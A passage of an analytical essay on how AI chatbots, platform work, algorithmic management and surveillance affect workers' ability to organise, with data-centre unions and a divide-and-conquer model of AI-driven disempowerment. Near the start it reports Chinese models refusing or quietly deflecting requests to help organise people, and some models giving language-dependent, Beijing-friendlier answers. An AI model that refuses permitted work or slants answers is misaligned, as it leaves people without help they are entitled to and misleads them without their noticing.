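The Chinese models refused more often when a request involved organising people, even when the organising supported the government. One of them, Kimi, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in China. The models were also more likely to avoid questions asked in Chinese, for example by directing the user to official channels. A worker who gets a polite answer like that may not realise the model has declined to help.

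Liu and colleagues could not show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, but Pan and Xu also found a large gap between Chinese and Western models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* compares models' answers to 145 political questions. According to CEIAS, refusal rates were 30% to 60% for Chinese models and up to 3% for Western ones. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that two Western models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Workers who speak different languages could therefore get different accounts of the same dispute.

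The American models' results are reassuring for workers in democracies, since the models refused none of the 288 requests set in foreign democracies. The study's design implies that 24 of these requests asked for help organising a strike, such as a one-day stoppage in Lyon and Marseille over the minimum wage. A driver in Lyon could probably have got help drafting a strike notice from any of the four models.

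Those strikes were protests about government policy, however, and the researchers used the models with their ordinary settings. An employer that provides its own assistant can instruct it, for example, to avoid the subject of unions. The experiment did not test that arrangement, which is more relevant to an AI-run institution. Workers with phones can get round a workplace assistant by opening another chatbot, if they realise there is a reason to.

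### AI on the workers' side

Ordinary chatbots do not seem to favour employers by default. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models on whether a four-day working week was better than a five-day one, and all ten leaned towards four days, some only slightly. This is only one question, and the models may just be following the published evidence, but a chatbot designed to please managers would probably lean the other way.

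Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI conversations led people to reject conspiracy theories, though others have led people to adopt them. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that popular chatbots dealt surprisingly well with 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, while some AI summaries in search engines were less reliable. But Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of four leading chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Chatbots may do better with a well-known falsehood than with the details of current events. A dispute at one depot would be harder still, because almost nobody outside it will have written about it.

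AI might help workers agree on what to demand. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had a model draft joint statements for small groups of people in Britain who disagreed about policy. Participants tended to prefer the model's statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. Offe and Wiesenthal thought workers were at a disadvantage because they have to settle so many differences among themselves before they can act. If some drivers want longer breaks and others want a human dispatcher, a model could draft a demand that both groups would strike for. But whoever provides the model could steer the compromise towards longer breaks.

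Cheap AI persuasion could help small organisations more than large ones, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest for charities and grassroots campaigners. A union branch run by volunteers could use AI to translate a leaflet, answer members' questions at night or work out whom to call before a ballot. A large employer could already pay consultants for similar work. This advantage depends on access to the models, and the companies that build them can decide which positions the models will argue for. If the same company supplied both the software that runs the warehouse and the assistant the union uses, the union would be relying on a supplier with a commercial reason to please the employer.

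Workers can also get arguments from a union campaign without using AI. *What's In Their Feed*, published by LRI Online, a consultancy that advises employers, warns its readers about campaign material featuring a character called Ava and her robot boss. Together with union research, this material gives workers a ready answer to each reassurance a manager might offer. The consultancy has an interest in worrying employers, but it also considers the campaign's grievance well chosen because it concerns "who decides which technology runs the floor".

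## Does fragmented and monitored employment stop workers from organising?

The haulage firm's drivers can check what a chatbot tells them because they meet in a canteen. They have worked beside one another for years, know which company pays them, and see where the goods go. Unions have usually relied on all of these conditions. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organiser starts by mapping who works with whom and who trusts whom, which takes many one-to-one conversations. If an AI-run institution bought labour one task at a time from people who never met, an organiser would have no such relationships to map.

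A shared workplace lets people see who has stopped work, and a known employer gives them somebody to make demands of. Workers who see the whole product can judge what their labour is for. They also need to stay long enough to trust one another, and simple arithmetic shows how much that matters. Suppose an organiser signs up 10 members a week, and a share q of the workforce leaves each week, members as often as anyone else. Membership stops growing when

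q × members = 10, so members = 10 / q

If organisers recruit ten workers a week and 1% of workers leave each week, membership could grow to 1,000. If 5% leave, it could grow only to 200. At Ford's 1913 turnover rate of 380% a year, or about 7.3% a week, the limit would be about 137. These limits are rough, because organisers recruit faster when a campaign is going well and a union can give people a reason to stay. But when jobs last only an afternoon, all the workers leave the same day.

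### Errands for software

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, comes close to this extreme. It offers *platform work*, which is work handed out task by task through an app or website. AI agents can search for people by place, skill and price, or advertise a task and choose among the applicants. The worker sends proof, often a photograph, and the site releases the payment. *RentAHuman*, a company profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, lists a staff of three and mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

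RentAHuman attracted a huge number of sign-ups but fairly little work. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every public listing on 20 February. For *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, Becher (2026) got a figure for finished jobs from a co-founder. Later sign-up counts come from JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* and RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*.

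| 2026 | People registered | Evidence of work |
|---|---|---|
| February | 539,000 | 303 listings with 12,049 places, about 295 of them filled |
| March | over 590,000 | about 5,500 jobs done, according to a co-founder |
| July | 776,000 | none given |
| December | over 787,000 | none given |

By March the site had about 107 registered people for every completed job. In February it had received some 173 applications for each place filled. Even the status "completed" means little, since 35 of the 37 listings with that status showed no worker taken on. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, offered to work for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. One agent sent Rogers ten messages in 24 hours about delivering flowers to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up.

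It is also unclear how much of the hiring AI does. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) audited 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of them. Human accounts had posted 676, and only 72 carried a label naming or linking to an agent or bot. The labels come from users or the platform and cannot show who designed or controlled a task.

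RentAHuman does not look like an institution that depends on its workers. They have almost no physical leverage, and fragmentation is only part of the reason. Hundreds of thousands of others are available to do the same errand, and often nothing important depends on it. Futurism found that the site's typical job was holding up a sign in a public place. If everyone refused that job, the main effect would be less publicity for some AI start-ups.

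### What can an errand worker know?

The site offers more evidence on whether workers can tell when an AI is hiring them. In February, 99 of the 303 listings had come through software channels rather than the ordinary web page, and the platform labelled the requester as human on all 99. Some of those labels may have been right, since people can use these channels too, but applicants had no way to tell. While applicants could not check who was hiring them, 241 of the 779 listings in YeckehZaare's audit asked for proof of the worker's identity.

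Workers who knew who had requested a task would still not know its purpose. JURIST's commentary, by an Iranian lawyer, describes how an agent could learn a person's daily routine by giving each of several strangers one small thing to observe. No worker would see anything wrong, because the errands are sinister only in combination, and only the agent combines them. The example is hypothetical, but an institution could split up its work in the same way, whether the goal was harmless or one that its workers would have refused as a group. In the software-run warehouse, the loaders would eventually notice that no pallets were going to the rural pharmacies, but forty strangers who each moved one pallet would not.

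The same commentary describes a 1986 thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen. A company replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and then buys back its own shares, leaving it with no staff or owners. Outsiders would hardly notice the change, but employees normally would, because they would see that the manager's office was empty. Errand workers are in the same position as outsiders, although they do the company's work.

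Ordinary workers don't always know the purpose of their work either. A docker may never learn what is in a container, but can compare notes with the same colleagues for years, and a union can question the employer on everyone's behalf.

Splitting work up also makes it harder for the institution to manage. Somebody has to describe each task to a stranger, check the result and deal with workers who don't turn up. That is tolerable for photographing a shop front but not for repairing a water main or running a loading bay at night, which require skilled people working as a crew. Andon Labs' agents could in principle have hired people by the errand, but they took on regular staff. An institution whose work is important enough to give workers leverage will often want the same people back the next day, and a stable workforce is part of what organisers need.

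### Being managed by software

Far more people work in stable jobs under *algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers. In a 2024 survey of 1,273 American workers, 69% reported some electronic monitoring, and 40% received schedules or tasks at least partly from automated systems, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). These workers may share a building and an employer, but software might still weaken the ties between them.

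Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues ran five studies with 3,153 people in total for *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation* (2023). In one, described in TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), about 1,000 online gig workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated a randomly chosen half of them, and a person guided and evaluated the rest. Afterwards the researchers invited everyone to give other workers advice on writing slogans. The workers managed by the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and their advice was worse, though their slogans were about as good as the other group's.

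The researchers think this happens because management by algorithm leads people to see others more as objects. In a further experiment, the effect appeared when an algorithm helped to evaluate performance, but not when it helped with scheduling and planning. Keeping a human manager alongside the algorithm did not remove the effect. Based on these results, software that rates the haulage firm's drivers would damage solidarity more than software that plans their routes.

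The slogan experiment is limited evidence about strikes. Its participants were strangers working online, and advising a competitor is a favour, whereas joining a strike may also serve the striker's own interests. People who share a grievance against the software might also feel closer because of it. The researchers also surveyed workers in transport, distribution and logistics and found the same reluctance to help, but regular social contact among workers offset it. This is a correlation, and more helpful people may simply seek more company. Still, it suggests that having somewhere to meet regularly, such as a depot canteen, gives workers some protection against this reluctance.

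Workers may also resent a machine less than they would resent a person. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave 382 people three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. A manager rated each attempt, and the rating determined the pay.

| Manager | Average pay per round | Effect on motivation, compared with a human manager |
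|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – |
| Human advised by AI | 26 cents | no clear change |
| AI following rules that people had defined | 18 cents | no clear change |
| AI trained on people's ratings of game videos | 11 cents | lower |

Dong and colleagues describe a route to "silent exploitation". Workers under a human manager felt unfairly treated when they were rated lower than they had rated themselves. Workers under a rule-following AI felt this less strongly, possibly because people don't take a machine's rating as an insult.

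The result is also less alarming because the rule-following AI differed most clearly from human managers in how seldom it rated workers above their own opinion of themselves. It was not clearly more likely to rate them below it. Much of the pay gap therefore came from human managers' generosity, and people rarely protest about missing a bonus they never expected. Participants also could not talk to one another, so nobody under the AI could learn that people with human managers were earning 11 cents more, which is the comparison a shop steward would normally start with. Participants did react when the AI was harsher still.

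### Amazon at Bessemer

The most detailed case of monitoring used against a union comes from Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. In 2021, 1,798 of the 5,867 eligible workers voted against joining a union and 738 voted for it. The sociologist Teke Wiggin, whose findings Boguslaw (2025) reports, interviewed dozens of workers and obtained records from the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees American union elections.

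Amazon used the devices that direct warehouse work to send workers messages against the union, along with questions that workers thought were meant to reveal who supported it. It sent more such messages through an app that workers could not easily ignore because they needed it for shifts and pay records. At compulsory meetings, staff scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records. Amazon also ran a programme to monitor more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them nominally private, for complaints and planned strikes.

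During the campaign, managers also enforced the software's quotas less strictly and stopped automatic dismissal for missing them. After the union criticised the almost fully automated personnel process, the company brought many human personnel managers into the warehouse. Wiggin calls this "algorithmic slack-cutting" and notes that the company could tighten the rules again after the vote.

Slack-cutting is a large concession made in advance, of the kind Friedrich described. For a few months, the threat of a union returned some decisions from software to people, which years of individual complaints and resignations had apparently not done. Because the workers gained this concession without winning a union, they had no means of keeping it.

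One lost election can't prove that surveillance is highly effective, though Boguslaw takes the result as proof. Only about one eligible worker in eight cast a counted vote for the union. Some of the others may have feared being watched, while others may have been satisfied with the pay, doubted this union or expected to leave soon. Wiggin had no similar unmonitored warehouse for comparison. Labour officials ordered a second vote over claims that Amazon had illegally influenced the first. The initial count of that second vote, in 2022, was much closer, at 993 to 875 against the union, with enough disputed ballots to change the outcome. Both sides contested the result for years.

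A better comparison is Amazon's warehouse on Staten Island in New York, where workers for the same employer voted for a union that same spring but have found it much harder to get a contract. In October 2026 the labour board was still asking an appeals court to uphold its order that Amazon negotiate with them (Law360, *NLRB Says Amazon's Union Vote Challenges Fall Short*). A judge had ruled in June that the company broke the law by refusing to recognise the Teamsters (Dent 2026, *Amazon ordered to bargain with Teamsters*). In November the Teamsters announced that they had organised Amazon drivers in Indiana, which the company disputes (Kingston 2026, *Teamsters say they’ve organized Amazon employees in Indiana; company demurs*). Monitoring has not kept Amazon's workers from organising, but several years of refusal and litigation can take away much of what they gain. If robots arrived during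 those years, the delay alone might let the company replace the workers before agreeing to a contract.

Reiber and colleagues looked for the same methods in 142 documents on union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They found 33 instances of surveillance and 19 of what they call spacing, the use of technology to keep workers apart. They chose campaigns in which technology was known to have played a part and did not seek out the employers' side, and one of them had helped to organise at Boston University. The counts therefore show that employers use these methods, but not how often the methods succeed.

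Automated management and surveillance tools do seem to be spreading. In surveys cited by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, union organisers reported that employers had used such tools against 14% of union election campaigns in 1999–2003 and 32% in 2016–2021. Monitoring probably works better on some workers than on others. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouses, cites earlier research that found it most effective on people who had never had stable employment and had no other job to go to. In the regime-change game, these workers have a high cost of striking, c, and monitoring raises it further by making dismissal more likely.

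However, unionised workers in the 2024 survey were 33% more likely than others to report regular automated monitoring. Employers may monitor unionised workplaces more, or union members may be more aware of what the software does because contracts require the employer to disclose it. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, but if it is the second, organising helps workers to recognise who or what is managing them, just as recognising this helps them to organise.

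### Facial recognition in China

If monitoring can suppress collective action, its effect should be easiest to see where a state combines it with policing. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

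It is harder to establish whether the purchases worked, because places that expect trouble buy more cameras. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how much people protest but which governments cannot control. In areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that favours protest led to less protest than it did elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the technology reduced unrest, but acknowledged that they could not estimate its effect directly. The purchases also helped the suppliers, which went on to produce more new software for both commercial customers and the government.

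The evidence is indirect in other ways. Protest counts come from news reports, which censors can influence, and a contract shows that an authority bought a system but does not show how the authority used it. Areas that buy cameras may also hire more police.

Facial recognition takes away the anonymity that demonstrators can hope for in a crowd, but strikers never had it, since any employer can see who is absent. Workers need privacy earlier, while a few of them are still finding out who else would join. An employer that identified them then could dismiss them before anyone else had heard of the plan. So the Chinese results probably apply best to organising that has barely begun, and to countries where the state would act on what the cameras found.

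### Couriers who organised anyway

Food couriers have gone on strike repeatedly, even though they ought to be among the hardest workers to organise. They work alone, an app directs them, many stay only a few months, and the company usually says it doesn't employ them. *Riders on the Storm* (2020), by Arianna Tassinari and Vincenzo Maccarrone, examines how couriers for Deliveroo in Britain and Foodora in Italy came to strike despite these obstacles.

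The couriers had no shared workplace, but the apps sent them to wait near clusters of restaurants, where they talked, and they set up chat groups to keep in touch between shifts. When Deliveroo tried to replace hourly pay with a fee per delivery in parts of London in August 2016, riders stopped work and protested for about a week. Foodora's couriers in Turin did much the same that October. Tassinari and Maccarrone think this solidarity depended on activists, supportive unions and a grievance that affected everyone at once.

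The strikers won limited concessions. In London the company stopped insisting that existing riders accept the trial, though payment per delivery later became normal. In Turin, Foodora raised pay from €2.70 to €3.60 a delivery, but several of the most active couriers could no longer get shifts. Five of them went to court. In 2020 Italy's highest court ruled that they were entitled to the protections of employees, but by then Foodora had left the country.

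*A Global Analysis of Worker Protest in Digital Labour Platforms* (Bessa, Joyce and colleagues, 2022) counted 1,271 protests by drivers and delivery workers in 57 countries between January 2017 and July 2020. Pay was the most common cause. The count comes from an index of platform worker protests that researchers at the University of Leeds keep, built mainly from news reports. The index can't show how likely any given worker is to protest, because it leaves out the far more numerous places where no protest happened. But it does show that people who work alone through an app can act together.

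Online groups appear to partly replace canteens as places for workers to talk. In *The Role of Digital Communities in Organizing Gig Workers* (2020), Michael Maffie found that ride-hail drivers who interacted more often with other drivers online were more interested in joining a drivers' association. Drivers who were already keen may, however, be the ones who seek out such groups. Reiber and colleagues cite research on unions of platform workers in which WhatsApp connected people who worked in different places and at different times. But an employer can also join or watch these groups, a weakness Amazon exploited.

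Unions of app-based workers in India called strikes for Christmas Day and New Year's Eve 2025, two of the year's busiest days for deliveries. They wanted better pay, an end to arbitrary account blocking, and an end to the promise of ten-minute delivery, which they considered dangerous. Organisers said that well over 100,000 workers took part on New Year's Eve. The companies offered higher fees to those who worked that evening, and the head of the group that owns Zomato and Blinkit said that both had delivered a record number of orders.

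The strike therefore seems to have failed as a use of physical leverage, for the familiar reason that workers could free ride. Free riding paid better than usual, because other workers' absence raised the fee for anyone who logged in. But the publicity reached the government, and in January the labour minister pressed the delivery companies to drop the ten-minute promise. Blinkit removed it from its advertising, though this changed little about how the app allocates orders. The workers won this without stopping the deliveries, because a state that had to consider voters and public opinion intervened for them. Kulveit and colleagues expect such help to become less dependable as AI spreads.

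The organisation behind the strikes has lasted longer than the gains. The Indian Federation of App-Based Transport Workers, one of the bodies involved, was founded in 2019 and has survived constant turnover in the workforce. A small group of committed people can keep a union going despite that turnover, but it is harder for them to know on the night of a strike how many other workers will stay logged out.

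### How many workers does this describe?

Task-by-task employment is still unusual among people who do physical work. In a 2017 US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, about 1% of workers had found paid tasks through an app or website in the previous week, and about 0.6% had done such tasks in person. Participation grew a great deal during the pandemic. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work* (Garin, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) reports from tax records that roughly five million Americans, or about 3% of workers, had platform income in 2021, though many earned little from it. No official figure gives the share among manual workers alone, but it is certainly higher for drivers than for plumbers or nurses.

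These figures leave out agency staff and subcontractors' employees, who may work in the same building as people they cannot bargain alongside. Even so, most of the people who could stop a port, a hospital or a food warehouse have a regular workplace and colleagues they know by name. Few of them in the United States have a union. About 10% of American employees were union members in 2025, and about 6% of those in private firms, compared with 20% of all employees in 1983. Most of that fall came before employers used apps to manage workers, so fragmentation by software cannot be the main cause. Indifference cannot be the main cause either, since Reiber and colleagues cite polls in which 71% of Americans approve of unions and nearly half of workers would vote for one.

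Union membership does not guarantee much influence over software either. In a 2025 survey of 1,634 American union members, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth found that 38% knew of at least one contract term on automated management or surveillance, most often a duty to notify workers. More than 40% were not sure what their contract said about it, and most felt they had no meaningful say in how their workplace used technology. Such terms were fairly common in construction, transport and the postal service, and least common in education and retail. Overall, the terms were not concentrated in the sectors where workers report the most monitoring.

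## Would workers affected at different times make common cause?

At the haulage firm, software could replace the dispatchers years before a robot could replace a driver. Something similar has begun in the American economy. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, while demand for data centres has created work for builders. The people with the strongest grievance may therefore have little power to stop anything, because the physical leverage belongs to workers who may not have a grievance yet.

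The drivers have a selfish reason to defend the dispatchers, because dispatchers are the people who can cancel a route, and when the last one leaves, no human will control the schedule. But the dispatchers gave the drivers orders, and some dispatchers had favourites. A driver who was pleased when the software ended the favouritism may not give up a week's pay to get the dispatchers back.

### A movement in parts

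Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model the problem as a series of battles. A movement that wants to stop AI from replacing people faces an opponent that wants the replacement to go ahead. The movement has total strength F, which stands for money, public support, morale and so on, and divides it equally among m parts. The opponent has strength sF and divides it among n parts. One part from each side fights at a time, so the opponent's strength in a battle, relative to the movement's, is

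r = (sF/n) / (F/m) = sm/n

The movement wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + r). It wins the whole conflict once it has won n more battles than it has lost, and it is beaten once it has lost m more than it has won. Its overall chance of winning is

q = (1 − rᵐ) / (1 − rᵐ⁺ⁿ)

or m/(m + n) if r is exactly 1. Suppose the opponent is twice as strong as the movement (s = 2) and has ten parts.

| Parts in the movement (m) | r | Chance of winning one battle | Chance of winning overall (q) |
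|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 83% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 71% | 84% |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 2 | 33% | 0.1% |

A united movement with half this opponent's total strength usually wins, because it faces the opponent one piece at a time. A movement of the same total strength split into ten parts has almost no chance.

Park and Tegmark's main conclusion is that complete unity is best, but they prove it only for a sufficiently strong opponent. In the table, a movement in two parts does slightly better than a united one, because a united movement is defeated if it loses the first battle. Unity is better when s is above about 2.5. At s = 5, a united movement wins half the time and a movement in two parts wins one time in six. In this model, a split between manual and office workers does serious damage only if the opponent is much stronger than the two groups together.

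The model gives every part the same strength, although an electrician, unlike a copywriter, can hold up a building site. It also doesn't allow a part to change sides. If a group with a fifth of the movement's strength joined the opponent when s was 2, the opponent would have 2.2 units of strength against 0.8, raising s to 2.75. If everyone else stayed united, their chance of winning would fall from 80% to about 73%, still far above the 33% they would have if the group stayed but the movement remained split into five parts.

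### Why a safe worker might hold back

In the second half of the model, each member decides whether to support greater unity. Supporting it costs c straight away. Victory would bring the member b every year afterwards, but the member discounts later years at a rate d. Unity is worth the cost if

(increase in q) × b / (eᵈ − 1) > c

Suppose an electrician would have to give up $5,000 of work to support displaced clerks. Victory is worth $2,000 a year to the electrician, and uniting the two groups would raise the chance of winning from 17% to 50%, as it does when s is 5. At a discount rate of 5%, the future benefits of victory are worth about $39,000 today. Raising the chance of winning by a third of the way from zero to certainty is therefore worth $13,000, so the electrician should help. At a rate of 50%, the benefits are worth only about $3,100, less than the lost work, so the electrician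 should keep working. Park and Tegmark call people with very high discount rates *myopic*.

Park and Tegmark use *defeatism* and *complacency* for two opposite mistakes about the opponent's strength. A defeatist who thinks the opponent is 20 times as strong as the movement would put even a united movement's chance of winning at one in 2,000, which is not worth $5,000. A complacent electrician who thinks the opponent has half the movement's strength expects to win at least 95% of the time whether or not the groups unite. Both stay at work, and so do people who underestimate what they stand to lose, whom Park and Tegmark call naive.

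Their last category is the *collaborationist*, who expects to gain if the opponent wins, so that b is negative. They treat this largely as a misperception or a moral failing. But a 58-year-old electrician with ten years of well-paid work ahead may be right to expect a gain, at least in money. Information about AI would not bring that electrician into the movement. Somebody would have to appeal to the electrician's conscience or offer a better deal.

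In the model, any single member can also veto greater unity. This removes the free-rider problem, because nobody can leave the sacrifice to others if one refusal ends the plan. Real strikes can succeed without everyone, so the model probably exaggerates the harm a few holdouts do and leaves out the temptation to be one of them.

Park and Tegmark offer some historical support, which they call preliminary. Packaging companies created the anti-litter group Keep America Beautiful, which in their account divided environmentalists who wanted to pick up litter from those who wanted less packaging. In Italy in 1796–97, Napoleon's 38,000 troops separated and beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians. These examples show that division can weaken a side, but Park and Tegmark do not compare them with divided movements that won or united ones that lost. Their military cases also confuse political unity with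 fighting together. In the First Balkan War of 1912–13, four separate states defeated the Ottoman Empire, a single state that had scattered its armies. The allies did not need to merge, or even to want the same things, as long as they fought at the same time.

### Offers that nobody has to pay

Workers can also fail to unite even when all of them understand their position. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) ask how rulers who impoverish most of their people can stay in power. In their model, two groups have to cooperate to remove the ruler. If one group proposes it, the ruler can tax that group heavily and offer the money to the other for staying loyal.

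A simplified version fits the warehouse. Suppose the way the software runs it costs every worker $1,000 a year, and the office staff ask the loaders to help them put a stop to this. The employer offers each loader a single payment of $5,000 to refuse. A loader who values next year's money at 90% of this year's, and so on for later years, works out what stopping the losses would be worth:

$1,000 / (1 − 0.9) = $10,000

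That loader should join the office staff. But for a loader who values next year's money at only 50% of this year's, the same sum comes to $2,000, and that loader should take the offer.

If the office staff expect the loaders to accept, they have no reason to ask, especially when they would be punished for asking, so the employer never has to pay.

The strategy depends on having the money to make the offer believable. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to work better for rulers with income from natural resources or foreign aid. A firm that had replaced its office staff with software might have a similar advantage, since it could offer the loaders part of the wages it had saved. The strategy also depends on weak institutions. A union contract that covered both groups could stop the employer from punishing whoever spoke first or making a separate deal with the loaders.

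The loaders might also refuse the offer because they expected to be next. They might not trust an employer that had just broken its promises to the office staff, although $5,000 in cash requires less trust than a promise of a job for life.

### The people who build data centres

AI companies cannot expand without data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and they need skilled manual workers to build them. About a third of these workers are union members, three times the share in construction as a whole, according to a survey cited in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026).

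The unions know how much the companies need them. *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026), from the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), quotes the union's policy statement: "The IBEW is essential to the future of AI." Unlike the truck driver Ron Theusch, who thought he could do nothing to control AI's future, the electricians' leaders plainly think they can affect it, and they have used their influence mostly to help the companies build.

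In 2026 North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of 14 trades, made agreements with OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm BlackRock to fund apprenticeships and bring more union members onto data-centre projects. The IBEW gave its members a toolkit for lobbying Congress against bans on construction. *Labor Unions Shape State Data Center Policy Debates* (2026), published by the sheet-metal contractors' association SMACNA, reports that unions have influenced or helped defeat proposed restrictions in Illinois, Pennsylvania, Colorado and Maine.

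In September several building unions joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a new lobby group, the American Infrastructure Alliance. The group presents itself as a coalition for responsible growth (American Infrastructure Alliance, 2026), but *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) describes its purpose as fighting moratoriums.

These unions are working against strong public feeling. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) cites a national survey in which 75% of respondents opposed new data centres in their own county. In November, voters passed 45 of 46 ballot measures to restrict them. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports J.P. Morgan's count of 40 of 41 local measures.

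In return, the unions have so far asked mostly about pay and who gets the work. MultiState, which follows state legislation, lists bills that would tie tax breaks or special electricity rates to prevailing wages, apprenticeships and project labour agreements, which set terms for everyone on a site. *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) describes one such agreement, covering about 700 union workers on OpenAI and Oracle's campus in Michigan. Project labour agreements usually forbid strikes until the job is finished, so construction workers give up much of their physical leverage in exchange for guaranteed work.

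This is less like Acemoglu and colleagues' model than it might seem, because the companies are paying openly and would have to pay builders' wages even if nobody opposed data centres. The training funds and promises of union hiring are closer to a reward for loyalty, and Labor Notes quotes a description of AI companies as "acquiring organized labor's political voice at the local level". But there is no sign that the companies bought off builders who were about to join the opposition.

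The money may still be moving from one group of workers to the other. Lichtenberg quotes Andy Challenger, whose firm counts layoffs, as saying that even if AI isn't replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is". If companies are cutting office payrolls to pay for data centres, part of a laid-off marketer's salary may end up in an electrician's wages. The ruler described by Acemoglu and colleagues makes such a transfer deliberately to prevent an alliance. A company could divide workers in much the same way just by spending its money where it expected the best return.

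### The builders' case

Goldman Sachs estimates that the types of construction most exposed to data centres have added 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than expected from the trend in construction. It also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg warns against subtracting one figure from the other, because the first is an estimate of growth above a trend and the second leaves out jobs that companies never filled. In June, Goldman separately estimated that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affected by about 11,000 jobs a month. At that rate, the losses would equal the construction gain after about 29 months.

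The boom matters far more in some places than the national totals suggest. Data centres account for at least 40% of the hours that union builders work around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of the hours worked through the electricians' local union in Washington, D.C., according to officials quoted by Public Source, a Pittsburgh news site. Fortune (2026) reports that a boilermakers' branch in south-western Pennsylvania, where power plants had been closing, took on no apprentices for four years and is now assembling a class of more than 200. An official there who supported a ban would be sending those apprentices away to protect office jobs that other people might lose later.

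The builders also doubt that refusing would achieve anything. Don Slaiman of the Washington electricians argued in the *New York Times* that if unions automatically say no, the jobs will go to states where unions are weaker. Park and Tegmark might call this defeatism, but it could be correct. About two-thirds of the workforce is outside the unions, so a union boycott would delay many projects but might not stop them.

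Some evidence counts against Slaiman. Companies want sites with cheap land and power and good fibre-optic connections, and Labor Notes reports that opposition is leaving them fewer places to go. Five states have suspended approvals, and about 700 cities and counties have passed bans or pauses. In Maryland, politicians put a project on hold even though the developer had promised $110 million for local schools and amenities. Residents have won these delays through votes and permits, without any physical leverage. If builders also refused to work on these projects, the companies would find it harder to move to another state, though the builders would bear most of the cost.

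The builders' position may also weaken over time. Construction jobs end when the building is finished, and Cameron reports that Goldman's economists expect AI to displace more workers after 2027. Builders who wait until office workers are losing jobs in large numbers could miss the time when a strike would be most effective. That would be a good reason for a patient builder to act early, but a weaker one for a builder who needs this year's wages to pay off a mortgage and who may keep working despite understanding the risk.

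Union leaders' statements may not reflect what members think. Labor Notes interviewed members of nine local unions that build data centres and heard complaints about conditions and lost power. An electricians' steward on an Amazon site in California described 58-hour weeks in crowded conditions. An apprentice in Ohio said there were almost no fully qualified electricians to train newcomers. Other members worried that the projects would raise their own electricity bills or make their unions outcasts in the community.

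The steward and the apprentice both used false names, because union officers don't want members to criticise the projects publicly. Silence on these sites is therefore weak evidence of support, for the reason Kuran gave. However, Labor Notes often criticises union leaders, and workers who agree to such interviews are probably more dissatisfied than their colleagues. The steward and the apprentice also complained mainly about their own jobs and unions. An employer could address many of these complaints with shorter hours and better training and still open the data centre on time.

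### The other unions

Unions of both office and manual workers want limits on data centres, which does not fit very well with Jacobin's description of the two groups as increasingly on opposite sides. These unions include the Office and Professional Employees, the Flight Attendants and National Nurses United, and they object mainly to AI that employers could use for surveillance, automation and breaking unions. Local unions of hotel and home-care workers have also joined coalitions against data centres, often because of the tax breaks. Most of these people do physical work, and nurses have at least as much physical leverage as electricians.

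Unions seem to divide more by what AI does for their own members. The Teamsters, whose members include truck drivers, want a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles. Bomey quotes the labour scholar Arthur Wheaton: "There is no single voice for labor." Even within Nevada, some unions wanted more data centre projects and others wanted a moratorium, although the dispute had not yet caused a major rift (Reynolds 2026, *Some Nevada unions love data centers*).

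This makes it less likely that manual workers will automatically act as a group, but it also means that builders' support for data centres is weak evidence of what nurses or drivers would do. An institution that runs a hospital with AI has to worry about the nurses rather than the electricians who wired the computers, because the electricians left years ago.

### Helping someone else's dispute

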